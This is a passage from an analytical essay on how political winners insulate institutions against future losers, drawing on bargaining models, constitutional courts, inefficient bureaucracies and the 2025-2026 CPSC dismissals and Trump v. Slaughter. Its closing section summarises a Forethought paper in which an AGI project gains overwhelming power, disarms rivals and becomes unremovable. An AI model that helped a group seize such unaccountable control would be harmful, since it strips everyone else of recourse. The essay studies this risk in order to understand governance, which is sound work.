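Even if the villagers handed over all the income from the land, the landlord would lose 1 by agreeing. The villagers would gain 3 and would willingly give up 1 or 2 of it in wages or interest. But they have no savings to pay with in advance, and they can't make a binding promise not to use their stronger position later. The landlord therefore refuses to negotiate, and the total stays at 18.

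A less powerful landlord would agree. If the landlord started with 12 and the villagers with 6, any deal that gave the landlord between 7 and 9 of the land income would benefit both sides. Busch and Muthoo's central result is that a small inequality in bargaining power is compatible with reform, but a large one tends to prevent it. Bigger gains from reform make agreement easier. If reform had raised the land income to 12 instead of 10, even the landlord who started with 16 could have gained, ending with as much as 17.

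A party may block a reform because agreeing to it would weaken that party in the next negotiation. If the landlord would keep the same advantage over wages and credit after the reform, the two sides would reach a deal however unequal they were. Even a party that starts out equal may block a reform if it would be much weaker afterwards and the later negotiation is important enough.

Busch and Muthoo also work out an example in which a tiny loss prevents cooperation. Two competing firms could raise their combined expected profits by about 2.5 per cent by sharing a research laboratory, but the firm with lower costs would lose some of its lead. Its own expected profit would fall by less than 0.1 per cent even if it paid none of the research costs, so it refuses. If the other firm could pay it a fee at the start, they would share the laboratory.

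These results partly answer Moe's doubt about bargaining models, since the landlord's power prevents the gain altogether rather than just affecting how it is divided. But the villagers still have the 2 they started with, so the landlord has not imposed a loss like the one the hill towns suffered. The landlord is more like the congressional committee that keeps a proposal from coming to a vote.

A legislature in which the villagers had a majority could break the deadlock by using public authority to redistribute the land without the landlord's consent, raising the total from 18 to 20. The landlord would lose at least 1 and, by Moe's measure, would be the one coerced.

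## Do winners who may lose power protect their gains or share them?

Moe expects the lake towns to insulate their agency against a future defeat. But they could also offer the hill towns a truce, in which each side, when in power, leaves the other's programmes alone. De Figueiredo built two mathematical games to work out when a truce would hold and when winners would rather insulate their programmes.

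### When rivals tolerate each other

In the first game, neither side can insulate its programme. Suppose the lake towns want their agency and the hill towns want mountain roads. In each period the lake towns govern with probability g and the hill towns with probability 1 − g. The side in power puts its own programme in place and decides whether to scrap the other's. A programme that stands alone is worth 1 a period to its supporters. If both programmes stand, each side gets b, which is less than 1, perhaps because each helps pay for the other's programme. A side without a programme gets nothing. Each period of delay multiplies a payoff's value by d, which is also less than 1.

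Each side tolerates the other's programme but threatens that, if the other breaks the truce, it will scrap that programme at every opportunity from then on.

Suppose the lake towns are in power and have an even chance of governing in each later period. If d is 0.9, all future periods together count nine times as much as the present one. If they scrap the roads, they get 1 now, but afterwards they have their agency only when they govern, for a total of 1 + 9 × 0.5 = 5.5. If they keep the truce, they get b in every period, for a total of 10b. They therefore keep the truce if b is at least 0.55.

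For any odds, the lake towns keep the truce if b is at least 1 − d(1 − g), and the hill towns keep it if b is at least 1 − dg. The truce lasts only if b reaches the larger of the two thresholds. At even odds, both are 0.55. If the lake towns govern 90 per cent of the time, the hill towns' threshold falls to 0.19, but the lake towns' rises to 0.91 because they have little to fear from retaliation. A truce is therefore easiest to sustain between evenly matched rivals.

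The truce depends on each side spending a good deal of time out of power, not on uncertainty itself. If the two sides took turns on a fixed schedule, b would need to be only 0.53, because the other side would punish a breach immediately.

A truce can hold in this game only if b is greater than 0.5, so the two programmes together must be worth more than one alone. That may be true because people dislike risk, because policies work better when governments leave them in place, or because the two sides care about different things, such as sewage and roads.

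Rivals who disagree about a single question can also compromise if they particularly dislike extreme outcomes. Suppose the hill towns want no sewage treated, the lake towns want all of it treated, and each side's loss grows with the square of the distance from its ideal. If d is 0.9 and each side is equally likely to govern, they could agree to treat any share between 33 and 67 per cent. If the hill towns govern 90 per cent of the time, the range falls to 10 to 30 per cent. Both sides still prefer a compromise to endless reversals, but the stronger side gets most of what it wants, as Knight would expect.

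Veto points make a truce harder to sustain. If changing a policy requires controlling several institutions at once, the side that wins more often can keep its programme even when control is divided, so it has less reason to compromise.

### When winners can insulate

In the second game, each side can insulate its programme only when it first governs. Nobody can scrap an insulated programme, but it keeps only a fraction, a, of its value.

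This example assumes that b is 0.5, which is too low for a truce, and that the other side doesn't insulate. A group with a 10 per cent chance of governing in each later period expects a total of 1 + 9 × 0.1 = 1.9 if it leaves its programme unprotected. If it insulates, it gets a now and whenever it governs, and half of a whenever its opponents govern, for an expected total of 5.95a. It therefore insulates if a is more than about 0.32. The same calculation for other groups gives the last column below, and the middle column comes from the first game.

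| Group's chance of governing | Lowest b at which it keeps a truce | Lowest a at which it insulates, if b is 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.19 | 0.32 |
| 50% | 0.55 | 0.71 |
| 90% | 0.91 | 0.95 |

A group that rarely governs would rather have an agency working at a third of its potential than one its opponents will soon abolish. If the group nearly always governed, it would refuse to give up even a tenth of the agency's value to protect it, because its opponents would seldom get the chance to damage it.

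Suppose insulation halves a programme's value. If one side governs 10 per cent of the time and the other 90 per cent, only the weaker side insulates. If each governs half the time, neither does. If an insulated programme instead keeps 80 per cent of its value, still only the weaker side insulates when the odds are lopsided, but both do when the odds are even. As rivals become more evenly matched, they are more likely to make the same choice, and the value lost through insulation determines whether they both insulate or both decline to.

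Insulation that only slightly reduces a programme's value can also destroy a truce that would otherwise hold. Suppose b is 0.8, a is 0.9 and the odds are even. Under a truce each side gets 0.80 a period. A side that insulates its own programme can scrap its rival's without fear of retaliation, and it averages about 0.82 if the rival's programme is unprotected. If both insulate, both programmes survive but each side gets only 0.72, so the rivals face a collective action problem of their own.

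De Figueiredo matches the first game to parliamentary systems, where legal safeguards offer little protection, and the second to presidential ones. Even odds should therefore encourage tolerance most reliably in parliamentary systems. In the United States, evenly matched rivals may both insulate their policies if they lose little by doing so.

### Did Moe pick unusual winners?

Moe illustrates the effect of political uncertainty with the Environmental Protection Agency and the Consumer Product Safety Commission. De Figueiredo objects that environmentalists and consumer advocates had long been shut out of power, so they had good reason to expect to lose it again. Moe doesn't examine the agencies that big business, the usual winner, created when it was in charge. If usual winners create most agencies and rarely insulate them, fear of losing power can't explain why government in general works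 badly.

This argument also implies that weak groups' policies work less well than those of dominant groups, because only weak groups' agencies are hampered by insulation. This may seem to justify keeping weak groups out of power.

Part of the disagreement is about the meaning of "political uncertainty". De Figueiredo defines it as closeness to even odds, so a group that is almost sure to lose faces very little of it. He acknowledges that if the term instead means a high chance of losing, the results support Moe's intuition, because the groups most likely to lose are the most willing to insulate their policies. The second definition seems closer to Moe's meaning, since the winners he describes worry about losing what they have. Moe can still be criticized for treating this worry as roughly the same for every group.

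De Figueiredo offers early radio regulation as a case of confident winners. By the mid-1920s stations were interfering with one another's signals, and broadcasters led a broad coalition that wanted government regulation. Congress created the Federal Radio Commission in 1927 and replaced it with the Federal Communications Commission in 1934. Congress gave both agencies wide discretion to act in the "public interest" and limited the courts' power to overrule them. This fits the theory, but listeners and religious groups wanted regulation too, so there were few opponents to guard against whether the founders were strong or weak.

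Trade policy is a better example, because the parties disagreed about it. Republicans, who wanted high tariffs, controlled both houses in 18 of the 30 Congresses between 1871 and 1931, while Democrats controlled both in only five. Each party generally undid the other's tariffs when it took power. In 1934 the Democrats tried to make their policy last by giving the president authority over tariffs, because they expected presidents of either party to favour freer trade than Congress did. The Republicans had never protected their own tariffs from repeal. The Democrats went on to hold the House of Representatives for all but four of the next sixty years, but their record in 1934 gave them little reason to expect that.

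### Why legislatures gave away power over budgets

One statistical test uses the item veto, which lets a state governor strike single items from a budget without rejecting the whole bill. Forty-three of the fifty American states have it. State legislatures proposed most of these provisions, which is odd because the item veto weakens whoever controls the legislature.

De Figueiredo (2001), in *Endogenous Budget Institutions And Political Insulation*, suggests that fiscal conservatives proposed the item veto when they expected to lose control. A conservative majority can keep spending down without the governor's help. But if it expects liberals to run the legislature for most of the next twenty years, it may give up some power now so that governors can cut liberal budgets later.

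The study uses state records from 1865 to 1994. It first had to establish which party was the conservative one. Republican legislatures spent more than Democratic ones until about 1912 and less afterwards, so the conservatives are Democrats in the earlier period and Republicans in the later one. It measures a party's strength by how often it had controlled both houses in the previous three legislatures. The main model covers 804 legislatures in states that had not yet adopted the veto, and gives these chances that a legislature would adopt it:

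| Record of the party now in control | Conservatives | Liberals |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | 6% | 1% |
| Average | 3% | 1% |
| Strong | 2% | 2% |

Conservatives with a weak record were three times as likely to adopt the veto as conservatives with a strong one. Neither conservative control alone nor a recent surge in spending explained adoption, which counts against the simpler explanation that conservatives adopted the veto just because they like small budgets.

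The evidence is suggestive but not strong. The key result is marginally significant, with a one-tailed p-value of 0.05 in the main model and 0.07 in one that adds spending data. Many states also adopted the veto while rewriting their whole constitution, when legislators may have traded it for something else, although the result held when de Figueiredo left those states out. The veto may also have offered little protection, since Holtz-Eakin (1988), in *The Line Item Veto and Public Sector Budgets*, found that item vetoes didn't change state budgets in the long run. That makes it harder to understand why legislators would give something up for the protection, though it doesn't refute an explanation based on what they expected.

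### Courts as insurance for losers

People who write a constitution can protect themselves on a larger scale by letting judges strike down laws. *Economic Analysis and the Design of Constitutional Courts* (Ginsburg 2002) compares this power to insurance, because a party that loses the first election under the new constitution can still challenge the government in court. If losing without a court would do the party 10 units of harm, and judges interfering with its own plans would do it 3, the party will want a court once its chance of losing passes 30 per cent.

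Ginsburg contrasts this with a theory closer to the cooperative account, in which a strong party accepts a court to reassure everyone else that it will keep its promises. On that theory, courts should be strongest where one party dominates, because small parties there have the most to fear. The insurance theory predicts that courts should be weakest there, because a party that expects to govern has no use for protection it would need only if it lost.

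French history fits the insurance theory. Charles de Gaulle, who was confident of winning elections, had his constitution drafted with a council that could review laws only before they took effect, and only when a few senior officials requested it. In 1974 President Valéry Giscard d'Estaing, whose party was small, extended the right to request a review to groups of opposition legislators, a right his party would soon be able to use.

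Ginsburg also compared the constitutional courts of 18 post-communist countries, measuring dominance by the gap in seats between the largest and second-largest party, or bloc of parties, after the first election under the new constitution. Courts had an average of 12.4 judges in the five countries where this gap was under 10 percentage points, and 8.4 in the five where it was 37 points or more. Where one party dominated, judges' terms also tended to be shorter, and ordinary citizens and lower courts were less likely to be able to bring a case. Neither of these two relationships was statistically significant, but the relationship between dominance and a combined index of court size, term length and access was.

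The number of judges is a strange measure of a court's strength. Ginsburg argues that larger courts make fewer mistakes, but a court of nine can restrain a government as firmly as a court of fifteen. The evidence is weak for the two features that matter most to a party out of power: whether it can bring a case and whether the judges are safe in their jobs. Ginsburg also had to measure the parties' strength after they had settled the constitution, because most of the earlier parliaments had only one party.

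Ginsburg and Versteeg (2014), in *Why Do Countries Adopt Constitutional Review?*, tested the idea on 204 countries between 1781 and 2011. They found substantial evidence that domestic electoral politics drives the adoption of constitutional review, and no general evidence that federalism, ideas or the spread of international norms does. *Institutional Foundations of the Uneven Global Spread of Constitutional Courts*, which covers 172 countries from 1947 to 2019, gives outside influence a larger role. It finds that the Venice Commission, a European body that advises governments on constitutions, has sped up the spread of specialised constitutional courts. The subjects differ slightly, since the first study covers constitutional review in general and many countries let ordinary courts review laws. But the commission was active in the post-communist world, so some of Ginsburg's 18 countries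 may have been following advice as well as insuring themselves against losing power.

Dictatorships are also awkward for the theory. Ginsburg wrote in 2002 that autocrats "have no need for judicial review", but Ginsburg and Versteeg report in *Models of Constitutional Review* that nearly three-quarters of constitutions in force provide for it, including those of many non-democracies. Some autocrats may also fear losing power, or may adopt a court that they expect to control, which would not provide insurance to anyone.

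### Courts as a refuge for threatened elites

The political scientist Ran Hirschl is more critical of the same courts. In *The Political Origins of the New Constitutionalism* (2004), he argues that strong courts come from an alliance of powerful economic interests, senior judges and established political elites who feel threatened. Politicians move decisions to the courts when they can no longer count on getting their way through elections, while still professing support for democracy.

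Hirschl developed the argument in *The Political Origins of Judicial Empowerment through Constitutionalization* from the cases of Canada in 1982, New Zealand in 1990, Israel in 1992 and South Africa in 1993. The more common explanation is that democracies learned from the Second World War to protect minorities from majorities. Hirschl replies that this can't explain why Canada or Israel acted when it did and not a decade or two earlier, or why Norway and Sweden protected individual freedom well with little enthusiasm for judicial review.

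Ginsburg and Hirschl agree on much of what happened in Israel. A secular elite of European Jewish origin had dominated politics for decades. From the late 1970s it could no longer be sure of winning, as power began to alternate between Labor and Likud and a religious party with a different base grew. In 1992 parliament passed two basic laws on civil rights, and the Supreme Court gained the power to strike down laws that violated them. Ginsburg argues that politicians who faced uncertain elections were insuring themselves against losing power, while Hirschl argues that an old elite was putting its preferences beyond the reach of a new majority.

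The two theories differ most usefully over who chooses the judges. Ginsburg's losers can't expect to make appointments after they lose, so they should want a method that no single party controls. In Germany, for example, each house of parliament chooses constitutional judges by a two-thirds majority, and in practice the main parties have shared the seats. Hirschl's elites, in Moure's summary, hand power to judges particularly when the elites control appointments and are fairly sure how the judges will rule.

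A court is closer to a truce when parties share appointments, because any party that loses power can use it, and closer to the insulated agencies in Moe's account when one group staffs it with sympathetic judges. Israel falls somewhere in between. In 1992 judges and lawyers held five of the nine seats on the committee that chose its judges, so no party controlled appointments. But if those judges and lawyers mostly came from the old elite, as Hirschl's argument suggests, that elite didn't need formal control of appointments.

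### Building an inefficient state on purpose

De Figueiredo's games treat each side's chance of governing as fixed, but a ruling group that expects to lose power can also try to improve its chances. Acemoglu, Ticchi and Vindigni (2006), in *Emergence and Persistence of Inefficient States*, model a rich elite that governs now but expects a democracy in which the poor majority will vote for higher taxes and more public services.

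The rich try to keep power by building a bureaucracy whose officials are hard to monitor. If the state can't easily tell whether its tax collectors are working, it has to pay them well above the going rate so that they are afraid of losing their jobs. The collectors know that a government of the poor would improve supervision and cut this premium, so they vote with the rich.

Suppose 40 of 100 voters are rich and 60 are poor, and 12 of the poor work for the state. Together the rich and the officials have 52 votes. An official earns 15, while other poor people earn 10. If the party of the poor wins, each official's pay falls to 10, but everyone gets new public services worth 3. An official would then have 13 instead of 15, so he votes with the rich. Paying 12 officials an extra 5 each costs the rich 60 in total, or 1.5 each, which is less than they would lose if the party of the poor won and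 taxed them 5 each.

The premium has to be large enough to win officials' votes but cost the rich less than the taxes it prevents. If it were 2, officials would get 12 without reform and 13 with it, so they would vote for reform. If it were 20, it would cost each rich person 6, which is more than those taxes. The elite may also hire more officials than it needs to collect taxes. If eight people could collect them all, the coalition would have only 48 votes, so the rich would hire four more.

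Acemoglu and colleagues find that an inefficient state is more likely where inequality is high, because the poor would then vote for higher taxes, and where people care more about the future. In their model, inefficiency is worthwhile only when power is expected to change hands, so an elite that expects to rule forever builds an efficient state, as does a permanent democracy.

In Moe's account, winners accept inefficiency in exchange for protection, while in this model the inefficiency itself protects them, because it gives officials a reason to defend the old order. The elite shares its gains with just enough people to avoid sharing them with the majority.

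The cases that Acemoglu and colleagues describe fit parts of this story. In Brazil about four million people had public jobs in the early 1980s, and traditional parties kept the support of even poor neighbourhoods in Rio de Janeiro. Brazil's spending on the poor differed little between military and democratic periods. Italy fits less well. The Christian Democrats enlarged the bureaucracy in the 1950s to fight off the Communists, but Italy was already a democracy and they were already winning its elections. Politicians everywhere hand out jobs for votes, so a bloated state doesn't by itself show that an elite built it in fear of democracy. To show that, one would need evidence that the bureaucracy got worse, or at least stayed bad, because rulers expected elections. Senegal comes closest, since President Léopold Senghor expanded the public sector substantially in the same years that he allowed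 more parties to compete, and his party kept much of its power.

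## How long protected institutions last

A coalition that restricts its own agency, or an elite that overpays its officials, gives something up now for protection later. This makes sense only if the protection lasts. Moe and Caldwell thought that in a presidential system it usually would. In a passage that de Figueiredo quotes, they write that once winners have put a programme into law, its survival is "virtually guaranteed". A repeal bill would have to pass every veto point that the original law passed.

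That seems too strong. Suppose opponents try to repeal the lake law once in each of five terms. If each attempt has a one in eight chance of succeeding, as in the earlier example of a presidential system, the law has a 51 per cent chance of surviving all five. If each has an even chance, as in the parliamentary example, the figure is 3 per cent. Veto points help, but for the law to have a 90 per cent chance of lasting five terms, each attempt could have only about a 2 per cent chance of succeeding.

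In the cooperative account, by contrast, institutions last because the parties to the deal still gain from it. Weingast and Marshall's committee system is stable because legislators have no reason to abandon it. If the lake agency worked the same way, it would be in danger as soon as a few lake towns lost interest.

Moe thinks this reasoning fails for agencies, because blocking a repeal takes fewer allies than passing the law did. Even if most of the lake towns stopped caring about the lake, their agency "can live forever as long as no new legislation is passed".

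### How many agencies survive

In *The Politics of Agency Termination* (2002), the political scientist David Lewis found that 62 per cent of the American agencies created between 1946 and 1997 had ended. Changes in who held power were a major cause. Alexander Hamilton had warned two centuries earlier that new leaders like to prove themselves by undoing their predecessors' work.

In a later article, Lewis found that agencies insulated from presidential control lasted longer than others. This supports Moe's view that design matters, but part of the difference may come from how much coalitions care about particular agencies. They probably take the most care in designing the agencies they value most, and they would also fight hardest to save those agencies, whatever their design.

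The finding that 62 per cent of agencies ended is stronger evidence against the old belief that agencies never die than against Moe and Caldwell. Their claim is about laws, and many agencies were not created by law. Howell and Lewis (2002), in *Agencies by Presidential Design*, found that presidents had created more than half of American agencies on their own authority. A later president can usually close such an agency without asking Congress, so veto points do little to protect it.

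### The dismissal of the product safety commissioners

Congress created the Consumer Product Safety Commission by law, and set staggered terms and limits on dismissing its members, so a new president might have to wait years for a majority. President Trump took control of it in 2025, less than four months after returning to office.

According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Boyle v. Trump*, two of the three Democratic commissioners received emails on 8 May that ended their appointments without giving a reason. The third could not get into his office the next day, and the acting chairman later told him by telephone that he had lost his job too. Bicycle Retailer and Industry News' *Fired CPSC commissioners' case officially closed by judge* (2026) reports that the three had voted that same month to keep representatives of the Department of Government Efficiency, Trump's cost-cutting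 team, from entering the building to dismiss staff.

The commissioners sued, and on 13 June a federal judge in Maryland, Matthew Maddox, put them back in office. They quickly reversed a decision to withdraw a proposed safety standard for lithium-ion batteries in electric bicycles and similar devices, according to Morrison Foerster's *From Fired to Rehired*.

They were back for less than six weeks. On 23 July, in *Trump v. Boyle* (2025), the Supreme Court suspended Maddox's order while the government appealed. In a short order, the Court reasoned that letting a dismissed official keep exercising executive power would harm the government more than losing the job would harm the official, but it did not decide whether the dismissals were lawful. Justice Elena Kagan, dissenting with two colleagues, objected that the majority had "negated Congress's choice of agency bipartisanship and independence".

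Product Law Perspective (2026) recounts that one of the two remaining commissioners resigned in August 2025, leaving acting chairman Peter Feldman as the only member. He ran the commission alone for about a year, although Congress had designed it with five members to prevent one person from running it.

### What the Supreme Court decided

The commissioners' case then had to wait for that of Rebecca Slaughter, a Democratic member of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) whom Trump had dismissed in March 2025. FTC members had much the same protection, and the two sides disagreed about whether a 1935 precedent, *Humphrey's Executor*, still held.

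William Humphrey was the kind of official that political winners, in Moe's account, hope to leave in office after they lose power. He was a conservative Republican who joined the FTC in 1925 and was still there after the Democrats won the 1932 election. Franklin Roosevelt wanted someone friendlier to the New Deal and dismissed him. The Supreme Court ruled unanimously that Roosevelt had no right to dismiss him, because Congress could protect members of commissions like the FTC. Humphrey had died by then, so his heirs collected his back pay. After the ruling, Congress created dozens of agencies with similar protections, including the Consumer Product Safety Commission.

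On 29 June 2026 the Supreme Court overruled that precedent by six votes to three in *Trump v. Slaughter*. Chief Justice John Roberts reasoned that the Constitution gives the executive power to one president, who must be able to dismiss anyone who exercises it. In his view, the FTC exercises that power when it makes binding rules, judges cases and sues companies.

Justice Sonia Sotomayor replied for the dissenters that Congress had relied on the 1935 ruling for ninety years. Within weeks of that ruling, the House of Representatives had copied the protection the Court had just approved into a bill creating a labour board. Sotomayor called the reversal a "bait and switch". She also argued that the other safeguards depend on the rule against dismissal. A president who can dismiss commissioners at will can cut short their long terms, and can get round a limit on members from one party by dismissing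 everyone from the other.

Roberts held that Congress's reliance on the old rule was not legitimate, because Congress had used the rule to take power that belonged to the president. In his view, agencies that escape the president's control often just become more obedient to Congress. This description does not fit Moe's winners, who want protection from future legislators as well as future presidents. But it is a fair challenge to the assumption that an independent agency is free of politics.

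The ruling covers only the FTC. The decisive step for the product safety commission came on 22 September 2026, when a federal appeals court reversed Maddox's decision, according to Bicycle Retailer and Industry News' *Appeals court upholds firings of CPSC members* (2026). Maddox closed the case on 30 November. The commission and the rest of its Act survive, but the president can now remove its members at will.

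The Federal Reserve, America's central bank, kept its protection. On the day of the Slaughter ruling, the Court also decided *Trump v. Cook* in favour of one of the bank's governors. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) reports that the Court upheld the governors' protection because of the bank's distinct history. Bomboy (2026), in *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director*, describes the ruling more narrowly, as a finding that the administration had not let the governor argue her case before dismissing her. Either way, Congress had given both bodies similarly worded protection and the judges struck down only the commissioners', so better drafting would not have saved it.

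### What this means for Moe's claim

Moe wrote that the rules of democracy protect an agency's "survival and structure". The product safety commission has survived, since nobody repealed its Act, but it lost the most important part of its structure without any new legislation.

It is hard to say how much the agency has lost in practice. Brien Lorenze, its executive director since March 2025, told senators that monthly recalls had risen by 73 per cent under him. But former staff said in Consumer Reports' *The Tiny Government Agency That Protects Americans From Dangerous Products Is Broken* that they feared the agency was weaker than ever after more than a year of cuts. Lorenze was seeking a seat on the commission when he gave his figure, and former staff may think poorly of the new management. The number of recalls also doesn't measure whether the commission is writing new safety rules.

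The protection had lasted for more than fifty years, which many coalitions would consider a success. The weakness in Moe's argument is that he counts only the veto points in the way of a new law. Opponents would have needed both chambers and the president to repeal the ban on dismissals, but they needed only five of the nine Supreme Court justices, whom presidents choose and the Senate confirms, to strike it down. Moe lists a larger role for the courts among the ways to insulate an agency, and the 1972 Act did let consumers sue if the commission refused to act. But giving the courts power to enforce the bargain didn't stop them from ruling that part of it was never valid.

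The ruling also makes it harder for Congress to take back the powers it gave these agencies, as Justice Neil Gorsuch pointed out although he had joined the Supreme Court majority. Congress may have granted such broad powers only because it expected the agencies to be independent. The president now controls those powers, and a president who likes having them will veto any bill that takes them back. Gorsuch calls this "a ratchet effect". If every member voted, Congress could grant a power with 218 votes in the House and 51 in the Senate, but would need 290 and 67 to recover it over a veto.

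In the lake example, suppose the region has a governor who can veto laws. The lake towns give their agency the power to bill any town for any plant because they trust its director, whom nobody can dismiss. A court then lets the governor, an ally of the hill towns, choose a new director. The agency starts billing the lake towns for everything. They still have a majority in the legislature, but they can't repeal their own law because the governor vetoes the bill. The hill towns keep control of the agency through the veto points that were supposed to protect it from them.

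In Moe's account, political winners fear that their opponents will abolish their agency or take it over. A law that is hard to repeal prevents abolition but can make a takeover worse. A coalition that does not trust the courts might therefore do better to give its agency narrower powers from the start.

### Was it law or restraint that protected the commissions?

Another of Gorsuch's observations supports the cooperative account. The law governing the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates financial markets, has no clause limiting dismissals, yet presidents generally treated the commission's members as though it did. If one commission could keep its independence for decades without a protective clause, and another could lose it despite having one, the clause alone can't explain why commissions stay independent.

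Presidents of both parties may have been keeping something like de Figueiredo's truce, in which each side leaves the other's appointees alone and expects the same in return. Sotomayor notes that more than a dozen presidents went along with independent commissions, with few disputes. But they may have done so because Roosevelt had lost in court and they expected to lose too. Judges had long assumed that the Securities and Exchange Commission had the usual protection, so its history can't show which explanation is right. A truce would explain why the arrangement ended suddenly, once a president thought he had more to gain from breaking it.

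In *Trajectory of Power*, Howell and Moe (2025) argue that Republican presidents came to want much greater control over the executive branch because their party opposed much of what the agencies did. They could rarely get Congress to repeal the agencies' programmes, so they turned to presidential power. Conservative lawyers supplied a theory of the "unitary executive", which holds that the president must control everyone who exercises executive power. Democratic presidents also want control, but in this account they mostly need the agencies to work.

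If Howell and Moe are right, opponents turned to a new constitutional theory to get around agencies' protections partly because repealing those protections in Congress was hard. This fits Moe's earlier work, since he always expected presidents to resist agencies that others had designed. But it means that protecting an agency only at its founding isn't enough, because opponents have decades to look for other ways to weaken it.

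The argument explains why politicians and lawyers promoted the theory, but not whether the theory is correct. Roberts based his opinion on the Constitution's text and on a debate in Congress in 1789. Republicans are also not the only ones who have wanted to dismiss commissioners. According to Gorsuch, Roosevelt was furious about losing in 1935.

### What Congress can still do

Congress has other ways to restrain a president's appointees. The Congressional Research Service suggests that Congress could require a minimum number of members to be present, or more than a simple majority of votes, before a commission acts. On a five-member commission where one party may hold at most three seats, requiring four votes for every decision would stop the president's party from acting alone.

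These rules would help people who want an agency to do little. The product safety commission already needed three members for a quorum, and that requirement did not bring back the dismissed commissioners. The commission's membership later fell too low for a quorum. In August 2026 the Senate confirmed Lorenze and Karen Sessions by 51 votes to 47, over the objections of 31 consumer and safety groups. The commission's *U.S. Consumer Product Safety Commission Welcomes Commissioners Sessions and Lorenze* (2026) dates the restored quorum to 8 September. A president who is content for an agency to stay idle can leave its seats empty, and no voting rule will make the agency act.

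### Constitutions that outlive their authors

Winners who don't trust ordinary laws can write their protection into a constitution, as outgoing dictatorships have often done. The political scientists Michael Albertus and Victor Menaldo calculate that more than two-thirds of the countries that became democratic after the Second World War did so under a constitution the old regime had written. In *Authoritarianism and the Elite Origins of Democracy* (2018), they argue that such constitutions shield the old elite from prosecution and redistribution, and that democracies that inherit them tend to redistribute less.

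Chile shows how this can work. General Augusto Pinochet's government wrote the 1980 constitution, and he left the presidency in 1990 after losing a referendum. Under his rules, some senators were appointed rather than elected, and the new president could not dismiss the heads of the armed forces. Pinochet remained head of the army until 1998. Each electoral district had two seats, and a coalition could win both only if it got more than twice as many votes as its nearest rival. If the left won 66 per cent of the vote in a district and the right 34, they got one seat each.

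Chile's Congress abolished the appointed seats in 2005 and replaced the electoral system in 2015. The first change passed after centre-left governments had gained influence over who filled those seats, so the right had less reason to defend them. This gives some support to the cooperative account, because a supermajority rule lets a minority keep an arrangement only while the minority still wants it. Moe can answer that the right had by then enjoyed fifteen years of protection that voters had never granted.

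The two-thirds figure shows how often old regimes got to write the rules, but it is weaker evidence of how much those rules achieved. A democracy may keep an old constitution because it is convenient, and an elite strong enough to write one probably has money and allies that would hold down taxes anyway.

Hungary's protected rules came from an elected government. In 2010 the Fidesz party and its ally won 53 per cent of the vote and 68 per cent of the seats in parliament. The following year they used that majority to adopt a new constitution, the Fundamental Law, without the support of any opposition party. Amending it takes the votes of two-thirds of all members. It also requires subjects such as elections, courts and the media to be governed by "cardinal laws", which parliament can change only with the votes of two-thirds of the members present. Constitutional judges serve for twelve years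 and the chief prosecutor for nine, so both can outlast two parliaments.

Moe and Caldwell would not expect political winners to insulate their gains in a parliamentary system, where the next majority can normally repeal whatever it likes. Hungary has a single chamber and a weak president, but a two-thirds rule creates a veto point there, since any group with more than a third of the seats can block a change. Hungarian winners could therefore insulate their gains much as American ones do.

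A two-thirds majority can undo this design, just as Fidesz used one to replace Hungary's previous constitution. The electoral system also gives a large bonus to whoever comes first. In 2014 Fidesz won 133 of 199 seats, exactly enough for two-thirds, with about 45 per cent of the party-list vote. A rival could benefit in the same way. With 132 seats, it would have to govern with Fidesz's protected laws and many Fidesz appointees, but with 133 it could amend the Fundamental Law and replace them all.

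### The easiest way in

These cases make more sense if we ask what opponents needed in order to undo each protection.

| Protection | What opponents need |
|---|---|
| US agency that a president created alone | Usually a later president's decision |
| US agency that Congress created by law | Both chambers and the president, or two-thirds of both chambers |
| Ban on dismissing US commissioners | The same, or five of nine Supreme Court justices |
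| Hungarian cardinal law | Two-thirds of the members present |
| Hungarian Fundamental Law | Two-thirds of all members |

Protection held best where opponents had only one way to change an institution and could not win enough votes to use it. It failed where opponents found an easier way than the one the designers had guarded against, as with the commissioners, or where the protected side stopped defending it, as with Chile's appointed senators. A high vote threshold also works poorly when a single election can give one side enough votes to meet it.

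The longer a protected institution lasts, the more chances its opponents have to undo it, and they need to succeed only once. Between 1935 and 2026 the Supreme Court's membership turned over completely several times, while the wording that protected the FTC's commissioners stayed the same. A coalition that wants its rules to last for generations has to consider who will interpret them, but it has very little control over that.

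## What rules might a dominant AI coalition write?

A dominant AI coalition is a group of states, companies or both whose lead in AI lets it set rules for others. Moe, Knight and the cooperative theorists wrote about agencies, customs and constitutions, not AI. Applying their theories to such a coalition takes some guesswork, partly because some of the institutions involved do not exist yet.

Their theories do suggest what to ask about any rule-maker. Does it hold public authority, and can people leave? If it does and they can't, it can impose losses on them, as Moe describes. Who agreed to the rules? Those people probably gain, but others may not. How likely is the rule-maker to lose power? That affects whether it will share its gains, insulate them or do neither. The answers vary a good deal:

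| Rule-maker | Public authority? | Can others leave? | Who agrees to the rules? | Could it lose power? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI project stronger than any outside government | No legal right, but overwhelming force | No | The project's members | Perhaps never |
| AI company, for its own models | No | Users can | The company, and users who accept its terms | Yes, to rivals or the state |
| US government, for AI companies | Yes | Only by moving abroad | Whoever can pass or block a law | Yes, at elections |

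### A project that becomes a world government

*AGI and World Government* deals with the first of these. Forethought, a research organisation, published it in January 2026 as work in progress that it did not plan to take further. The paper is about artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do any intellectual work as well as people can.

Whoever builds AGI has to decide whom it will obey. Forethought thinks the obvious choice is the project's governing board, which would also have the final say over changes to the AGI's instructions. If the AGI then speeds up AI research, it could soon lead to superintelligence, AI far more capable than any human. By then the project might be able to automate almost the whole economy, raise an army, disarm other military powers without bloodshed and prevent rival systems from being built. Nobody could then force the project to hand power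 back, though it could still choose to.

Forethought calls this speculative. It depends on how fast and for how long AI improves, and on how far the project can manage without outside suppliers. It also assumes that the builders can make the AGI do what they intend.

Such a project would have no legal right to govern the world, so it would not hold public authority as Moe uses the term. That would make little difference to outsiders, because the project, like Moe's winners, wouldn't need the losers' consent. Emigration wouldn't help, because there would be nowhere else to go.

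Forethought asks which features would become more attractive if this might happen. It wants governments to lead the project and more than one to control it. The members should be democracies with fixed, weighted votes, under a charter that expires after some years. Countries outside the project should receive large benefits and believable assurances that it won't violate their sovereignty. Forethought holds these views weakly and doesn't claim the features are best all things considered.

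### Who would be inside?

If a company built AGI, the system would by default answer to the company's chief executive, or to its board and largest shareholders. Forethought objects that nobody designed or tested company governance for ruling a population. It also expects a government to take over such a project anyway, in a hurry and without that government's allies. Moe's contrast between firms and governments supports the objection, because people outside this firm would have to live by its rules too.

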